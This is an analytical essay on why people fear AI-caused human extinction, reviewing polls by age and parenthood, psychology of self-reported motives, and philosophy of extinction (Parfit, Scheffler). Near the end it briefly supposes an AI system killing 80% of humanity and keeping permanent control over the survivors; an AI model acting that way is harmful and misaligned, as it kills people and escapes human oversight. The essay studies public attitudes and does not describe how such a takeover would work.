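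Kinder said news of possible extinction horrified her because of her children. Anyone asked to guess why a mother of three felt that way would give the same reason. She may well be right, since common-sense explanations often are. But she read the warnings a minute or so after hugging her youngest child, and if she had read them an hour later at her desk, she might have thought first of the economy or of her own death. She has no way to observe how much the hug led her to think of her children.

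Other people's reactions can matter as much as the content of a warning. The parent who wrote about the universe and the son also describes a friend who already knew the arguments, but for whom the danger became real only after somebody in a similar family situation reacted strongly to it. Seeing a comparable person frightened seems to have turned the friend's belief into worry, but people are unlikely to write that under "main reason".

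People invent reasons on serious subjects as well as for trivial choices like stockings and detergents. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg had people fill in a survey on moral and political questions, then secretly reversed the meaning of some statements before asking them to explain their answers. More than half argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. Shopping is still a somewhat weak comparison for a parent's fear. Nobody has a good reason to prefer one of four identical pairs of stockings, so shoppers who must explain their choice have to invent one, whereas a mother has an excellent reason to fear her child's death.

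People who have thought little about AI are especially likely to have to invent a reason. When Pew asked Americans whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, about a third were not sure, according to Yam, who compares them to undecided voters. If such people need to explain why AI is dangerous, they can easily name a famous film. The film may have contributed to their worry, as Yam suggests, but their mentioning it doesn't show that it did.

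*Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), by the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, argues that people can report fairly accurately what they are paying attention to, and go wrong mainly when they have to infer something they never observed, such as a cause. By that standard, a father who says he pictures his daughter whenever he reads about AI is probably right. If he also says that she is the reason he worries, that is less certain, because it implies that he would worry less if he had no daughter. He can't observe that himself, so the only way to test the claim is to compare parents like him with similar people who have no children.

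### The pressure to sound self-interested

Even people who know their motives may not report them. In *The Norm of Self-Interest* (1999), the psychologist Dale Miller argued that Americans are often under pressure to give self-interested explanations for things they did for other reasons, and that they do so. In his account, they believe that self-interest drives most behavior and come to think that it should, at least in the sense that an action makes sense only if the person gains something. Miller cited the sociologist Robert Wuthnow, who found that volunteers tended to explain their generosity by saying that the work gave them something to do or got them out of the house.

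Miller and Rebecca Ratner found that people also overestimate how much self-interest drives others. They asked students whether they would give blood, either for nothing or for $15. The payment raised the share who were willing by about ten percentage points, but students predicted it would raise the share among their peers by nearly thirty. In later experiments, Ratner and Miller found that people who opposed a policy but had no personal stake in it felt less comfortable campaigning against it, partly because they expected others to resent their involvement or be puzzled by it.

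This problem is acute for longtermists. Someone who says she works on AI safety for the sake of people in the year 12,000 will probably have to explain herself at length, but nobody will ask why she would rather not die at 45. Both reasons may be true, but Miller's work suggests that she will give the second reason more often than its importance to her warrants. Alexander's advice to lead with the danger to the listener has the same effect, though he recommends it as a way to persuade people, while Miller describes something people do without planning to.

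The evidence for this norm comes mostly from American students and everyday choices such as giving blood, so the norm may be weaker elsewhere. It also doesn't perfectly fit the statements about AI, because if people felt bound to sound narrowly self-interested, more of them would talk about their own deaths. Coxon's "our lives" includes his own, but Bengio and Hinton each took care to exclude themselves, and Kinder spoke about keeping her children alive.

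### How well self-interest predicts political views

Political scientists have spent decades checking whether people with more at stake in a policy hold different opinions about it. David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed the results in the early 1990s and found that material self-interest usually predicts Americans' views on policy only weakly. Party loyalty, ideology and attitudes to social groups predict those views much better.

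Sears and Funk defined self-interest as the fairly near-term effect of a policy on the material well-being of a person *or their immediate family*. A mother who acts to protect her son therefore counts as self-interested in this research, and the weak results apply to children as well as to oneself. Some of the studies were specifically about children and relatives. In the 1970s, courts ordered some American school districts to bus children to schools outside their neighborhoods to end racial segregation. Sears and his colleagues found that white adults whose own children might be bused were hardly more opposed than other white adults, while racial attitudes and conservatism made a large difference. In another study, Americans with relatives or close friends serving in Vietnam held much the same views of the war as everyone else.

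If worry about AI follows the same pattern, people's politics and their trust in technology companies should predict it better than how much they personally stand to lose. Consistent with this, YouGov found that concern about AI ending humanity rose steeply among liberals and hardly at all among conservatives.

Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban dispute the general conclusion. They argue that researchers define self-interest too narrowly and then compare people with the same party and ideology, even though people may have chosen these partly out of self-interest. Someone who favors generous unemployment benefits because he is a Democrat may have become a Democrat because he was often out of work. A comparison among Democrats would then hide much of the effect of self-interest. This criticism is plausible for taxes and welfare, which parties have fought over for generations, but it is weaker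 for AI extinction, since few people can have joined a party years ago because of the danger AI would pose to them.

Worrying about something is also different from having an opinion about a policy. The parents Sears studied may have been anxious about the buses and supported the policy anyway, and surveys of policy views would not have measured that anxiety. So this research gives more reason to doubt that fear for their children determines what people want governments to do about AI than to doubt that parents feel such fear.

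### Is extinction an exception?

Self-interest does shape opinion when the stakes are large and obvious. In 1978, California homeowners supported Proposition 13, which cut property taxes sharply, much more than renters did. Smokers are far more likely than non-smokers to oppose cigarette taxes and smoking bans. Jack Citrin and Donald Green reviewed such cases in 1990 and concluded that self-interest matters most when the stakes are visible, tangible, large and certain.

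The Vietnam draft is the closest parallel to AI catastrophe because it put lives at risk. In December 1969 the government drew birthdays at random to decide the order in which it would call up young men. *Caught in the Draft* (Erikson and Stoker, 2011) used a study that interviewed high school seniors in 1965 and again after the draw. Men with low numbers, who were the most likely to have to fight, became more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote for Democrats than men with high numbers. Some of the difference remained in the 1990s.

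Tiffany Davenport (2015) found that the draft lottery affected parents too. Those whose sons had drawn bad numbers were more likely to vote in 1972, mainly in towns that had already lost somebody in the war.

These results seem to contradict the earlier finding that having relatives in Vietnam made little difference, but the lottery studies are more convincing. Families with a son in the army may already have been more supportive of the military, which would offset any fear for his safety. The lottery removed that problem by randomly giving otherwise similar men different risks. Danger to one's own life or a son's can evidently change what people think and do.

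The stakes of extinction are at least as high as those of the draft, but the threat is much less clear. A man with lottery number 10 knew that the army would almost certainly call him, roughly when, and what would stop it. People who read about AI find that researchers as eminent as Hinton and LeCun disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, and they can't be sure that any particular law would make one less likely. Davenport's result suggests that even a known danger moves people more when they have seen somebody nearby die of it, and nobody has yet seen AI destroy a society.

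So extinction is probably an exception for the few who are convinced it is near, but not for most of the public. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade has at least as serious a personal stake as many men who faced the draft, but a person who merely tells a pollster that AI might threaten humanity one day is more like a voter thinking about the national debt.

Extinction also makes self-interest hard to detect. Researchers look for it by comparing people who have more at stake with people who have less, such as homeowners with renters in studies of property taxes, but extinction would kill both groups. If everyone in a town were 40, had no children, believed the same forecast and worried about AI only because they wanted to live, they would all worry about equally. A survey there would find no link between personal stake and worry, even though self-interest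 caused all of the worry. Real people differ in how many years they have left and whether they have children, but those differences give researchers much less to compare than property taxes did. A weak link between personal stakes and worry about AI would therefore be poor evidence that people aren't afraid for themselves.

### Why people may prefer to mention their children

Miller's norm encourages people to mention a personal stake, but another pressure discourages them from naming their own survival. A healthy man of 50 who tells a senator he is afraid of dying may seem timid or self-absorbed. If he says he is afraid for his daughter, he still has a personal stake and also sounds like a good father.

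People also respect concern for one's own children more than putting strangers first. In *What We Owe to Family* (2020), Ryan McManus, Max Kleiman-Weiner and Liane Young asked people to judge characters who had helped either a relative or a stranger. Participants thought less of characters who chose the stranger when they could help only one of the two. A parent who said that people living thousands of years from now mattered more than her own son would probably meet the same disapproval, even from people who admire generosity to strangers.

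Campaigners have long known that people are more likely to listen to someone who speaks as a parent. Kinder's proposed name recalls Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which Candy Lightner founded in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her 13-year-old daughter. In 1961 tens of thousands of American women demonstrated against nuclear weapons tests under the name Women Strike for Peace, and spoke as mothers about the radioactive fallout in their children's milk. Amy Swerdlow, a member who later wrote the group's history, described how it presented its members as ordinary housewives, although many of its leaders had years of political experience. The women did fear for their children, but they also had political reasons for opposing the arms race, which they mentioned less because those reasons would have made them easier to dismiss.

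Both pressures favor mentioning children, so in public people probably overstate how much of their worry about AI is for their children and understate how much is for themselves or the distant future. Nobody has measured how large the distortion is. Researchers could get some idea of it by asking one random group of parents face to face why they worry about AI, and another through an anonymous form. If parents mentioned their own deaths much more often on the form, those interviewed in person were probably holding back. The comparison would not reveal motives that parents hide from themselves.

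The distortion is also smaller for some speakers than for others. Hinton was born in 1947, so a catastrophe in 15 years would take little of his own life. When he says that he fears for younger relatives and not for himself, he is easier to believe than a 40-year-old would be.

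## Do parents and younger people worry more?

If people fear AI catastrophe mainly for their own sake, the young should worry more than the old, and if they fear it mainly for their children, parents should worry more than childless people of the same age. Americans under 30 worry more about AI ending humanity than those over 65, though probably not only because they have longer to live. Nobody seems to have tested the prediction about parents properly, but research on climate change suggests that having a child only slightly changes how much people worry.

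### Age and the fear of extinction

The clearest age figures come from a poll of 1,000 American adult citizens that YouGov ran in April 2023.

| At least somewhat... | Under 30 | 65 and older |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending the human race | 60% | 30% |
| Concerned about human extinction from any cause | 62% | 29% |
| Likely that humanity will end within ten years | 30% | 13% |

Each age group probably contained only about 200 people, so the true gap on AI could be ten points narrower or wider. The gap is still too large to be due to chance, and YouGov's poll of more than 20,000 adults earlier that month also showed a strong age effect.

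The age gap in worry about AI fits self-interest, but the answers about other threats fit it less well. If younger people worry more about AI because they have more years to lose, they should also worry more about nuclear weapons and world war, but age made no difference to concern about either. The age gap for asteroids and alien invasion was about as big as for AI.

The Cold War may explain the exception. Americans who were over 65 in 2023 grew up when schoolchildren practiced hiding under their desks, and they may have kept a fear of nuclear war that makes up for having fewer years to lose. But this history doesn't explain why young people are so much more concerned about aliens.

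Some of that difference may come from careless answers. YouGov surveys people who volunteer to take surveys, and some of them click without reading. In 2022 Pew asked people in a similar survey whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said yes. Careless answers raise reported concern most for threats that few people fear, such as aliens, and much less for nuclear war, which two-thirds of people fear anyway. But they can't explain the whole gap on AI. If 12% of young people said they were concerned whatever the question, and the other 88% were exactly as concerned as people over 65, the total for the young would be about 38%, not 60%.

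Young people are also more likely to expect extinction soon. People under 30 were a little over twice as likely as people over 65 to be concerned about extinction, and a little over twice as likely to expect it within ten years. YouGov pointed out that the age gap in concern is wider in percentage points (33, compared with 17 for expecting extinction in the next decade and less for longer periods). That seems to suggest that young people are more concerned for a given level of risk, but the two gaps are about the same in proportion. To separate belief from self-interest, a pollster would have to compare, say, 25-year-olds and 70-year-olds who all put the risk at 10% over the next decade. If the younger group were still much more worried, the years they have left would be a more plausible reason.

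The age gap also suggests that people don't worry mainly about their children. Americans over 65 are half as likely to be concerned as those under 30, most of whom have no children yet. Most Americans over 65 do have children, and many have grandchildren who would be in the middle of their lives if a catastrophe came in 2050. If family were the main concern, older people would have nearly as much reason to worry as anyone.

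### Does the pattern still hold?

Recent figures on worry about AI extinction by age are hard to find. A Politico poll in September 2026 found concern about AI destroying humanity across age groups, according to The Express Tribune, but the published results don't show how much the groups differed. The other evidence from 2026 comes from broader questions about AI.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July. They came from a panel that recruits at random, so it should contain fewer careless volunteers. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters from web panels in June. The youngest group is 18 to 29 in the first survey and 18 to 34 in the second, and the oldest is 65 and over in both.

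| Answer | Youngest | Oldest |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative (Annenberg) | 47% | 30% |
| That impact will be *very* negative (Annenberg) | 30% | 14% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 74% | 70% |
| Support formal safety review of advanced AI models (AIPI) | 44% | 74% |

Young people therefore remain more pessimistic about AI, and other polls mostly show the same. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that people under 30 were more concerned about the pace of development than people over 60. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (2026) also found that older adults were more often unsure, which by itself lowers their share of worried answers.

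Much of this pessimism may be about work. By June 2026, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 61% two years earlier, while those 65 and older were a bit less likely to expect it (Pew Research Center, 2026). In the spring, 44% of people aged 30 to 49 told Annenberg they were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 8% of people over 65, nearly three-quarters of whom don't work. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that Generation Z was the most pessimistic about jobs. A student who expects AI to ruin the job market would call its impact negative even if she didn't fear for her life, so questions about AI's impact are a poor substitute for one about extinction.

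AIPI's result is the hardest to reconcile with self-interest, because the youngest respondents, who have the most years to lose, were the least likely to want safety reviews, and 35% of them were opposed. Dislike of the Trump administration, which would carry out the reviews, can't explain this, since about six in ten people in both age groups disapproved of the president. However, Annenberg found almost no age difference in views on regulation. AIPI took attention checks into account, but some careless young volunteers may have remained, and random answers would lower the measured support for any popular policy.

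Familiarity with AI could also affect the age gap, though its link to worry seems to have reversed. In 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. The two groups were equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so the users weren't simply more anxious in general. In Annenberg's 2026 survey, 54% of non-users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users.

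The questions differ, and so do the groups of people who used AI. ChatGPT was still new in April 2023, and people who often used such tools had probably read a lot about them, including the warnings. By 2026 about four in five adults had used AI in the past month, and the rest must include many who avoid it because they dislike it. Non-users made up 15% of the youngest adults and 34% of the oldest. The age gap in 2026 would therefore probably be wider than 17 points among people who use AI equally often.

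Politics can't explain the 2023 age gap, because liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned then. It could explain part of a gap measured today, because young Americans are more liberal than old ones, and YouGov found that by September 2026 liberals were far more concerned than conservatives. Exposure to news matters too, since 34% of adults under 30 told Annenberg they had heard a great deal about AI, three times the share among people over 65.

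Still, age is not a good guide to what a particular person thinks. Travis M., writing for the research group Clearer Thinking, reports that demographics barely explain who worries about AI.

### Parents and people without children

No published poll on extinction or loss of control seems to compare parents with childless people of the same age, or mothers with fathers. AIPI's tables, for example, divide voters by sex, party, race, education, 2024 vote and age, but not by whether they have children.

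Polls that single out parents tend to ask about things other than AI catastrophe. Capita's *Parents Fear AI, But the Risk to Families Is Not Evenly Distributed* (2025) reports that only 19% of parents with children under 12 expect AI to make their family more economically secure. YouGov's *Parents of children under 18 are more likely to say parents should* found that 40% of parents with children under 18 thought it was a bad idea to ask AI for parenting advice, compared with 52% of other adults, and that parents were more open to AI in general. Neither result shows whether parents fear extinction more than other adults do, since a parent who is willing to use AI may still fear that it will kill their children.

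A pollster could easily ask respondents whether they have children, but comparing all parents with everyone else would be misleading because parents are older on average. Suppose that 60% of people under 30, 45% of those aged 30 to 64 and 30% of those aged 65 or over worry about extinction, and that having children makes no difference at any age. The table uses made-up but plausible age distributions for parents and non-parents.

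| | Under 30 | 30 to 64 | 65 and older | Total who worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with children | 10% | 60% | 30% | 42% |
| People without children | 50% | 40% | 10% | 51% |

People without children appear nine points more worried only because more of them are young. Even if having children raised worry by five points at every age, the overall figure for parents would be only 47%, so they would still appear less worried.

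Many polls count only people with children under 18 as parents, which can reverse the error. Retired people whose children have left home then count as non-parents, and since older people worry less, they lower the level of worry in that group. The definition also leaves out parents who worry about their adult children. A 70-year-old woman who is terrified for her 40-year-old son would count as a non-parent, as would Hinton, who says he fears for his children.

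Comparing people within narrow age bands would solve most of this, but other differences would remain. Women and men may answer questions about risk differently, and their proportions can vary by age. In AIPI's sample, 59% of voters aged 35 to 49 were men and 61% of those over 65 were women.

Religion is probably a bigger problem. In a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, evangelical Christians were among the people most concerned that AI threatens humanity, according to Business Insider. Religious Americans also tend to have more children and to have them earlier, so a 26-year-old mother is more likely to be devout than a childless woman of the same age. She may worry about the end of civilization because of what she hears in church.

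Worry about AI may also affect who becomes a parent. Someone convinced that AI will kill everyone within a decade may decide not to have children, which would make the childless group more worried and hide any effect of parenthood. Environmental worry seems to rarely influence the decision this way. In Germany, people's environmental concern generally didn't predict whether or when they had a first child, although concerned people born before 1970 did wait longer.

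### Does having a child make people worry more about the climate?

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by interviewing the same people before and after they have a child. Nobody seems to have done this for AI, but several teams have done it for climate change, which also threatens children's futures.

The largest of these studies, *From parenthood to planet care* (Zoch and Kapelle, 2025), used 108,340 observations from a German survey that has followed the same households every year since 1984. The study tracked concern from two years before a birth to ten years after it. Because it compares each person with themselves at other times, a mother who has always been anxious or religious can't create the appearance of an effect.

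The birth of a child had only a minor effect on environmental concern, and the effect differed between fathers and mothers. According to the University of Oldenburg's *Does the birth of a child change parents' environmental concerns*, fathers became significantly more worried about climate change, especially after the birth, while mothers became considerably less worried and stayed that way as their children grew. But concern about the environment in general rose slightly among mothers and fell slightly among fathers. The headline of The Star's 2025 article, *No, new parents don't think about climate change*, is therefore too strong, at least for fathers.

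Mothers' climate worry did not rise, so parents' concern for their children's future does not automatically become concern about every threat to it. Perhaps the mothers had less attention to spare, since mothers usually do most of the baby care. In CNN's interviews about AI, mainly mothers described their fear, but the German results are a reason not to assume that mothers in general worry more than fathers.

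Studies that followed people in Britain and New Zealand didn't find a general increase either. In the British study of about 18,000 people, parents did a few environmentally friendly things slightly less often after having a new child. Only parents who were already very concerned about the environment became a little keener to live sustainably, and only after their first child.

An American study, Gazmararian's *Valuing the Future* (2024), points the other way. It compared changes in the views of new parents with changes among similar people who had not had a child. Support for climate policy rose more among the new parents, and the difference lasted for at least two years. In a separate experiment, prompting people to think about children made them more focused on the future. Marginal Revolution's *Time Preference, Parenthood and Policy Preferences* (2024) notes that the sample of new parents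 was small, so the German result deserves more weight on the question of worry. Both results could be right, because a parent may come to favor a carbon tax without worrying more about the climate than before.

AI could have a larger effect than climate change. Few German parents expect global warming to kill their child, but a mother who believes Hubinger's estimate thinks hers has a more than one in ten chance of dying within a decade. Most parents have not accepted such an estimate, though, and for them AI is probably much like climate change, a serious but uncertain threat that competes for their attention with school runs and unpaid bills.

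Parents may also pick up worries *from* their children, which studies of births would largely miss. In an experiment in North Carolina, Danielle Lawson and her colleagues (2019) arranged special lessons on climate change for some middle-school students. Their parents became more concerned than other students' parents, and the effect was strongest among fathers and conservatives. If the same happens with AI, a father whose 13-year-old daughter comes home frightened by a video about extinction may start to worry because she persuaded him rather than because he fears for her life.

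To find out whether having a child makes people worry more, researchers would need to ask a very large panel about extinction from AI every year. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both the spring and summer of 2026, but at American birth rates only about a dozen of them would have had a baby in the four months between interviews.

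## Is extinction seen as the death of living people or the loss of a future?

Extinction would both kill everyone alive and prevent future lives, so polls can't easily show which loss people mind more. Experiments can better separate the two by asking people to compare extinction with a catastrophe that leaves survivors.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked whether the step from peace to 99% is greater than the step from 99% to 100%. Counted in deaths, the first step is 99 times as large, but Parfit thought the second mattered more, because a few survivors could rebuild and extinction would end human history. He expected most people to disagree with him.

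### Testing Parfit's prediction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested the prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad. Of these, 78% said it would, and most felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent it.

The researchers then recruited 1,251 British adults online and asked them to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. More than four in five participants ranked no catastrophe best and 100% worst. The researchers asked this group which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. They counted people who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

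Each participant saw one of five versions, chosen at random. In one, the victims were zebras, whose disappearance would have little effect on humans. In another, nobody died, but 80% or 100% of people became unable to have children. A third kept the human deaths and added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, explaining that humanity could recover from the loss of 80% but not from extinction. In the last, if anyone survived, humanity would eventually enjoy a very long, utopian future without war, crime or depression.

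The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans and ran two of its versions with 196 Oxford students. The table shows how many of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
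| Kills people, with a reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Kills people, with a utopia if any survive | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit was right about most people, at least when the question came without further prompting. Almost all the other versions of the question produced a clearly higher share than the basic one. The exception was the sterility version among Americans, where the rise from 19% to 29% could have been due to chance.

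The researchers also gave the basic and utopian versions to 71 people, mostly from the effective altruism movement, who considered reducing risks to humanity's survival the most important cause. Among those who gave the expected ranking, 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version, and 35 of 37 did in the utopian one. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgement may be a key reason why people devote themselves to the cause. Some may also have adopted the judgement after joining the movement, where Parfit's argument is well known.

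### Do people focus on the immediate deaths?

Schubert and colleagues infer that people who read the basic version think mainly of the victims. A catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's 8 billion people causes 6.4 billion deaths, and extinction adds another 1.6 billion. Anyone who judges by deaths will therefore see a greater difference between no catastrophe and 80% than between 80% and extinction. People presumably feel less for individual zebras than for humans, and sterility kills nobody, so both versions should draw attention away from the victims and towards the survival of the species. The reminder had a similar effect without changing the number of deaths, which suggests that many people hadn't thought about the long term.

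The results fit this explanation, but they don't show whose deaths people had in mind. In the basic version, a participant might reason that the smaller catastrophe would give her an 80% chance of dying and extinction would raise it to 100%, so most of the harm to her own prospects would come with the smaller catastrophe. For a parent of two, extinction would add even less, because the chance that both children survived the smaller catastrophe would be only 4% if it killed people at random. The zebra and sterility versions remove both the danger to the participant and her family and the mass death of strangers. The researchers write that people "feel strongly for the victims", but people who were thinking only of themselves and their children could have given the same answers.

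Setting the catastrophe 200 years away would help to show whether their concern extends to strangers.

People may also have thought about the future and discounted it. Participants given the basic version weren't told what happens to the survivors. Someone who thinks that losing 80% of humanity would end civilization for good has already counted most of the lost future in that catastrophe. Others may not expect much of the future. In the preliminary study, Americans on average expected it to be only about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future thought extinction was worse than others did.

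The reminder had "the long-term consequences" in bold type, so some participants may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted. The utopian version was the only one to mention that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some of its large effect may come from concern about that loss rather than about the happiness of people not yet born.

Even so, because participants were assigned to groups at random, the gap between 23% and 77% means that roughly half of the British participants would have changed their answer if they had read about the utopia instead of the basic version. Schubert says in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), that people's views on the subject may be unusually unstable, partly because most have hardly thought about it. The basic result is therefore good evidence of what comes to mind first,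 but weak evidence that people don't care about the future.

About a quarter of the British participants and a third of the Americans didn't find extinction uniquely bad even when humanity would otherwise have reached a utopia. Some of them may hold a person-affecting view.

### Do people want humanity to continue?

Other studies suggest that few people hold such a view strictly. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. On average, participants thought it was good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones, whereas on a person-affecting view creating a happy person is neither good nor bad in itself. The Americans in Schubert's preliminary study were less sure that a new happy person makes the world better, and their answers averaged only slightly above the middle of the scale.

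People also give reasons of both kinds when they can choose more than one. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans to rate the strength of various reasons why extinction might be good or bad. The strongest reasons for thinking it bad were that it would wipe out all human progress, that it would betray a duty to protect future generations, and that it would cause pain to those who died. In a separate study, 251 Americans thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they considered even a painless one bad.

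These people rated reasons they were given, and might have mentioned only the deaths if they had written their own. But the ratings show that people who care about the pain of the dying don't reject the other reasons.

People who want future generations to exist may want as many happy lives as possible, or may want humanity itself to last. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues tried to separate these preferences in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*. They compared two futures, one with 1 million people alive at any time for 300,000 years and the other with 1 billion alive at any time for 300 years. Both contain 300 billion years of human life, with the same total number of people and equal happiness. People preferred the smaller humanity that lasts longer, although they should have been indifferent if they cared only about the amount of happiness.

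Self-interest can't easily explain this preference, because everyone now alive will be dead long before even the shorter history ends. But some participants may have pictured a world of a million people as less crowded and polluted, even though both worlds were supposed to be equally happy. The researchers presented this experiment on a poster and don't appear to have published it in full, since their 2026 paper reports different studies. This finding therefore deserves less weight than the results on Parfit's question, which the researchers replicated.

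Some philosophers defend the preference for a longer history. Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, like a great work of art. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that letting humanity die out would wrong past generations, who made sacrifices for later ones. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, objects that if survival has a value of its own, it could make up for lives that are bad for the people living them. Suppose that slightly more than half of future lives will be just barely not worth living, and the rest just barely worth living. The extra value of survival could then make this future better than extinction, even though the people in it would on balance be worse off than if they had never existed. Fanciullo thinks defenders of the extra value can avoid this result only by arbitrarily restricting when it counts.

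Coleman's team planned a follow-up study to test a more personal explanation, that people find more meaning in their own lives if they know humanity will last a long time.

### Scheffler's argument that the living need a future

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler had already argued for something similar in *The Afterlife* (2012). Scheffler, who doesn't believe in life after death, uses "the afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after we die. He asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die.

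He thinks most people would be horrified by the asteroid even though they wouldn't live to see it. Much of their horror would be for the people they love, but he thinks they would also lose interest in many things they do now. A cancer researcher may happily work towards a cure that she doesn't expect in her lifetime, but she might see little point in continuing if she learned that everybody would die a month after her.

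People might also be less willing to have children who were certain to die within a month of their parents. Amia Srinivasan remarks in *After the Meteor Strike*, in the London Review of Books, that parents may not be surprised that what happens after their death matters more to them than their own lives. But Scheffler means something broader, so he needs an example that doesn't involve grief for one's children.

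Scheffler discusses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which no one has had a baby for more than 25 years. Nobody has to die early, and there are no particular future people to grieve for, but humanity will end with the people now alive. Most people sink into apathy and despair, and Scheffler thinks roughly the same would happen in reality. Medical research and efforts to improve society would lose much of their point, and perhaps even books and good food would give less pleasure. But he thinks people would still want relief from severe pain, and friendship would probably still matter to them.

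Scheffler thinks people in such a world would be horrified even if robots could provide all the care they needed in old age, so the selfish worry that nobody would be left to look after them would not fully explain their despair. He also doubts that they would despair only because they had grown up expecting humanity to continue. He thinks people who had always known they were the last generation would probably not be much happier, and might never have had confidence in the value of what they did.

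If Scheffler is right, a person can care about humanity's future for the sake of her own life, without accepting longtermism. A childless 85-year-old who has spent her career studying Parkinson's disease doesn't expect to be alive in 2050, but she may dread an AI catastrophe that year because it would make her work useless. Age is therefore an imperfect guide to whether someone's worry is self-interested.

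### Is this concern for others, and how far does it reach?

Scheffler notes that everyone now alive will die within about a century, yet nobody treats this as an emergency, whereas the end of births would seem a catastrophe. He concludes that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival and that of the people we love. He takes this to show that people are less egoistic than they think.

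The philosophers Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt rejected this conclusion. As Mark Johnston explains in Boston Review, they think people have a self-regarding reason to want humanity to continue, because their own lives would otherwise seem empty. Such a reason may extend only a few generations ahead. Johnston recalls the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe will one day break apart. The scene is funny because that day is billions of years away, but the boy would have a point if it were six months away.

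Scheffler replied that whether or not we call this "egoism" matters little, since people would still be deeply vulnerable to the fate of strangers who don't yet exist. This is a fair answer about the word, but it doesn't settle how far into the future people's concern extends. On his argument, the Parkinson's researcher has a strong reason to care about the next century or so, when doctors might use her results, and a much weaker one to care about the year 12,000.

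The claim that future strangers matter *more* than loved ones is harder to defend. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, points out that in James's novel everyone now alive will die and nobody will replace them. The combination seems catastrophic, but that doesn't show which part is worse. He compares it to crossing a desert with a basket of apples and oranges. A traveler who loses the apples can live on the oranges, but she dies if she then loses those too. That doesn't make the oranges more valuable, because she could have lost the fruits in the opposite order.

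Johnston suggests a more direct comparison, in which either everybody you love dies in an hour, or they live out their normal lives and humanity ends after the last of them has died. Many parents would surely choose the second to save their children. Johnston also argues that something we need in order to value anything doesn't have to matter more than the things we value. Nothing would matter to us without the Big Bang, but we don't care about it more than about our friends. Scheffler had anticipated a similar point. He says that if a mineral deficiency made us lose interest in our work, it would only be a cause, whereas the end of humanity would seem to us a *reason* to lose interest. This distinction explains why the future matters to us, but not why it should matter more than our friends.

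Hiller concludes that philosophers should ask social scientists how much people value future generations. The sterility version of Parfit's question provides some evidence, because 100% sterility is the situation in James's novel, while 80% sterility leaves humanity with a future. If people cared above all about humanity continuing, most should have found the difference between 80% and 100% sterility greater than the difference between none and 80%. Only 47% of the British participants and 29% of the Americans did. The answers don't refute Scheffler, who was predicting how people would feel if they lived in such a world. Sterility also deprives people of children they may badly want, and most of that harm comes with the first 80%. But humanity's continuation doesn't seem to be most people's main concern when they first consider the question.

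### Family and the future together

For most people, concern for humanity's future probably doesn't conflict with concern for the people they love. People think of the deaths first, but many also care about the future once somebody mentions it, and they endorse both reasons when they can. A parent can want her daughter to reach old age and also want there to be a world in which her daughter can have grandchildren. The two concerns conflict mainly when people have to choose between them, as in Johnston's example, or when they must decide whether to risk humanity's future for cures that would save people alive today.

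None of this evidence is specifically about AI. Schubert and colleagues didn't say what caused the catastrophes they described, Scheffler writes about an asteroid and infertility, and the experiment on how long humanity lasts doesn't involve a particular threat. Coleman and colleagues (2026) asked about extinction in general, with advanced AI as one of several possible causes. Nobody seems to have asked people Parfit's question with AI as the cause of the catastrophe, and their answers might be different.

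AI might outlast us. Scheffler briefly considers a new species of non-human persons that appears just as humanity dies out. He thinks this might be some consolation, depending on what the species was like and how its history related to ours, but he doubts that it would seem as good as our own survival. People who regard AI systems as humanity's heirs might therefore mind the loss of the human future less, though they would have just as much reason to fear for their children.

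AI could also destroy humanity's long-term future without killing everyone. Parfit thought extinction was much worse than the death of 99% of people because the survivors could recover. If an AI system killed 80% of humanity and kept permanent control over the rest, the survivors might never recover. A longtermist would have almost as much reason to fear this catastrophe as extinction, and so would a parent, because their children would probably die.

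## Do messages about children or personal danger move people more?

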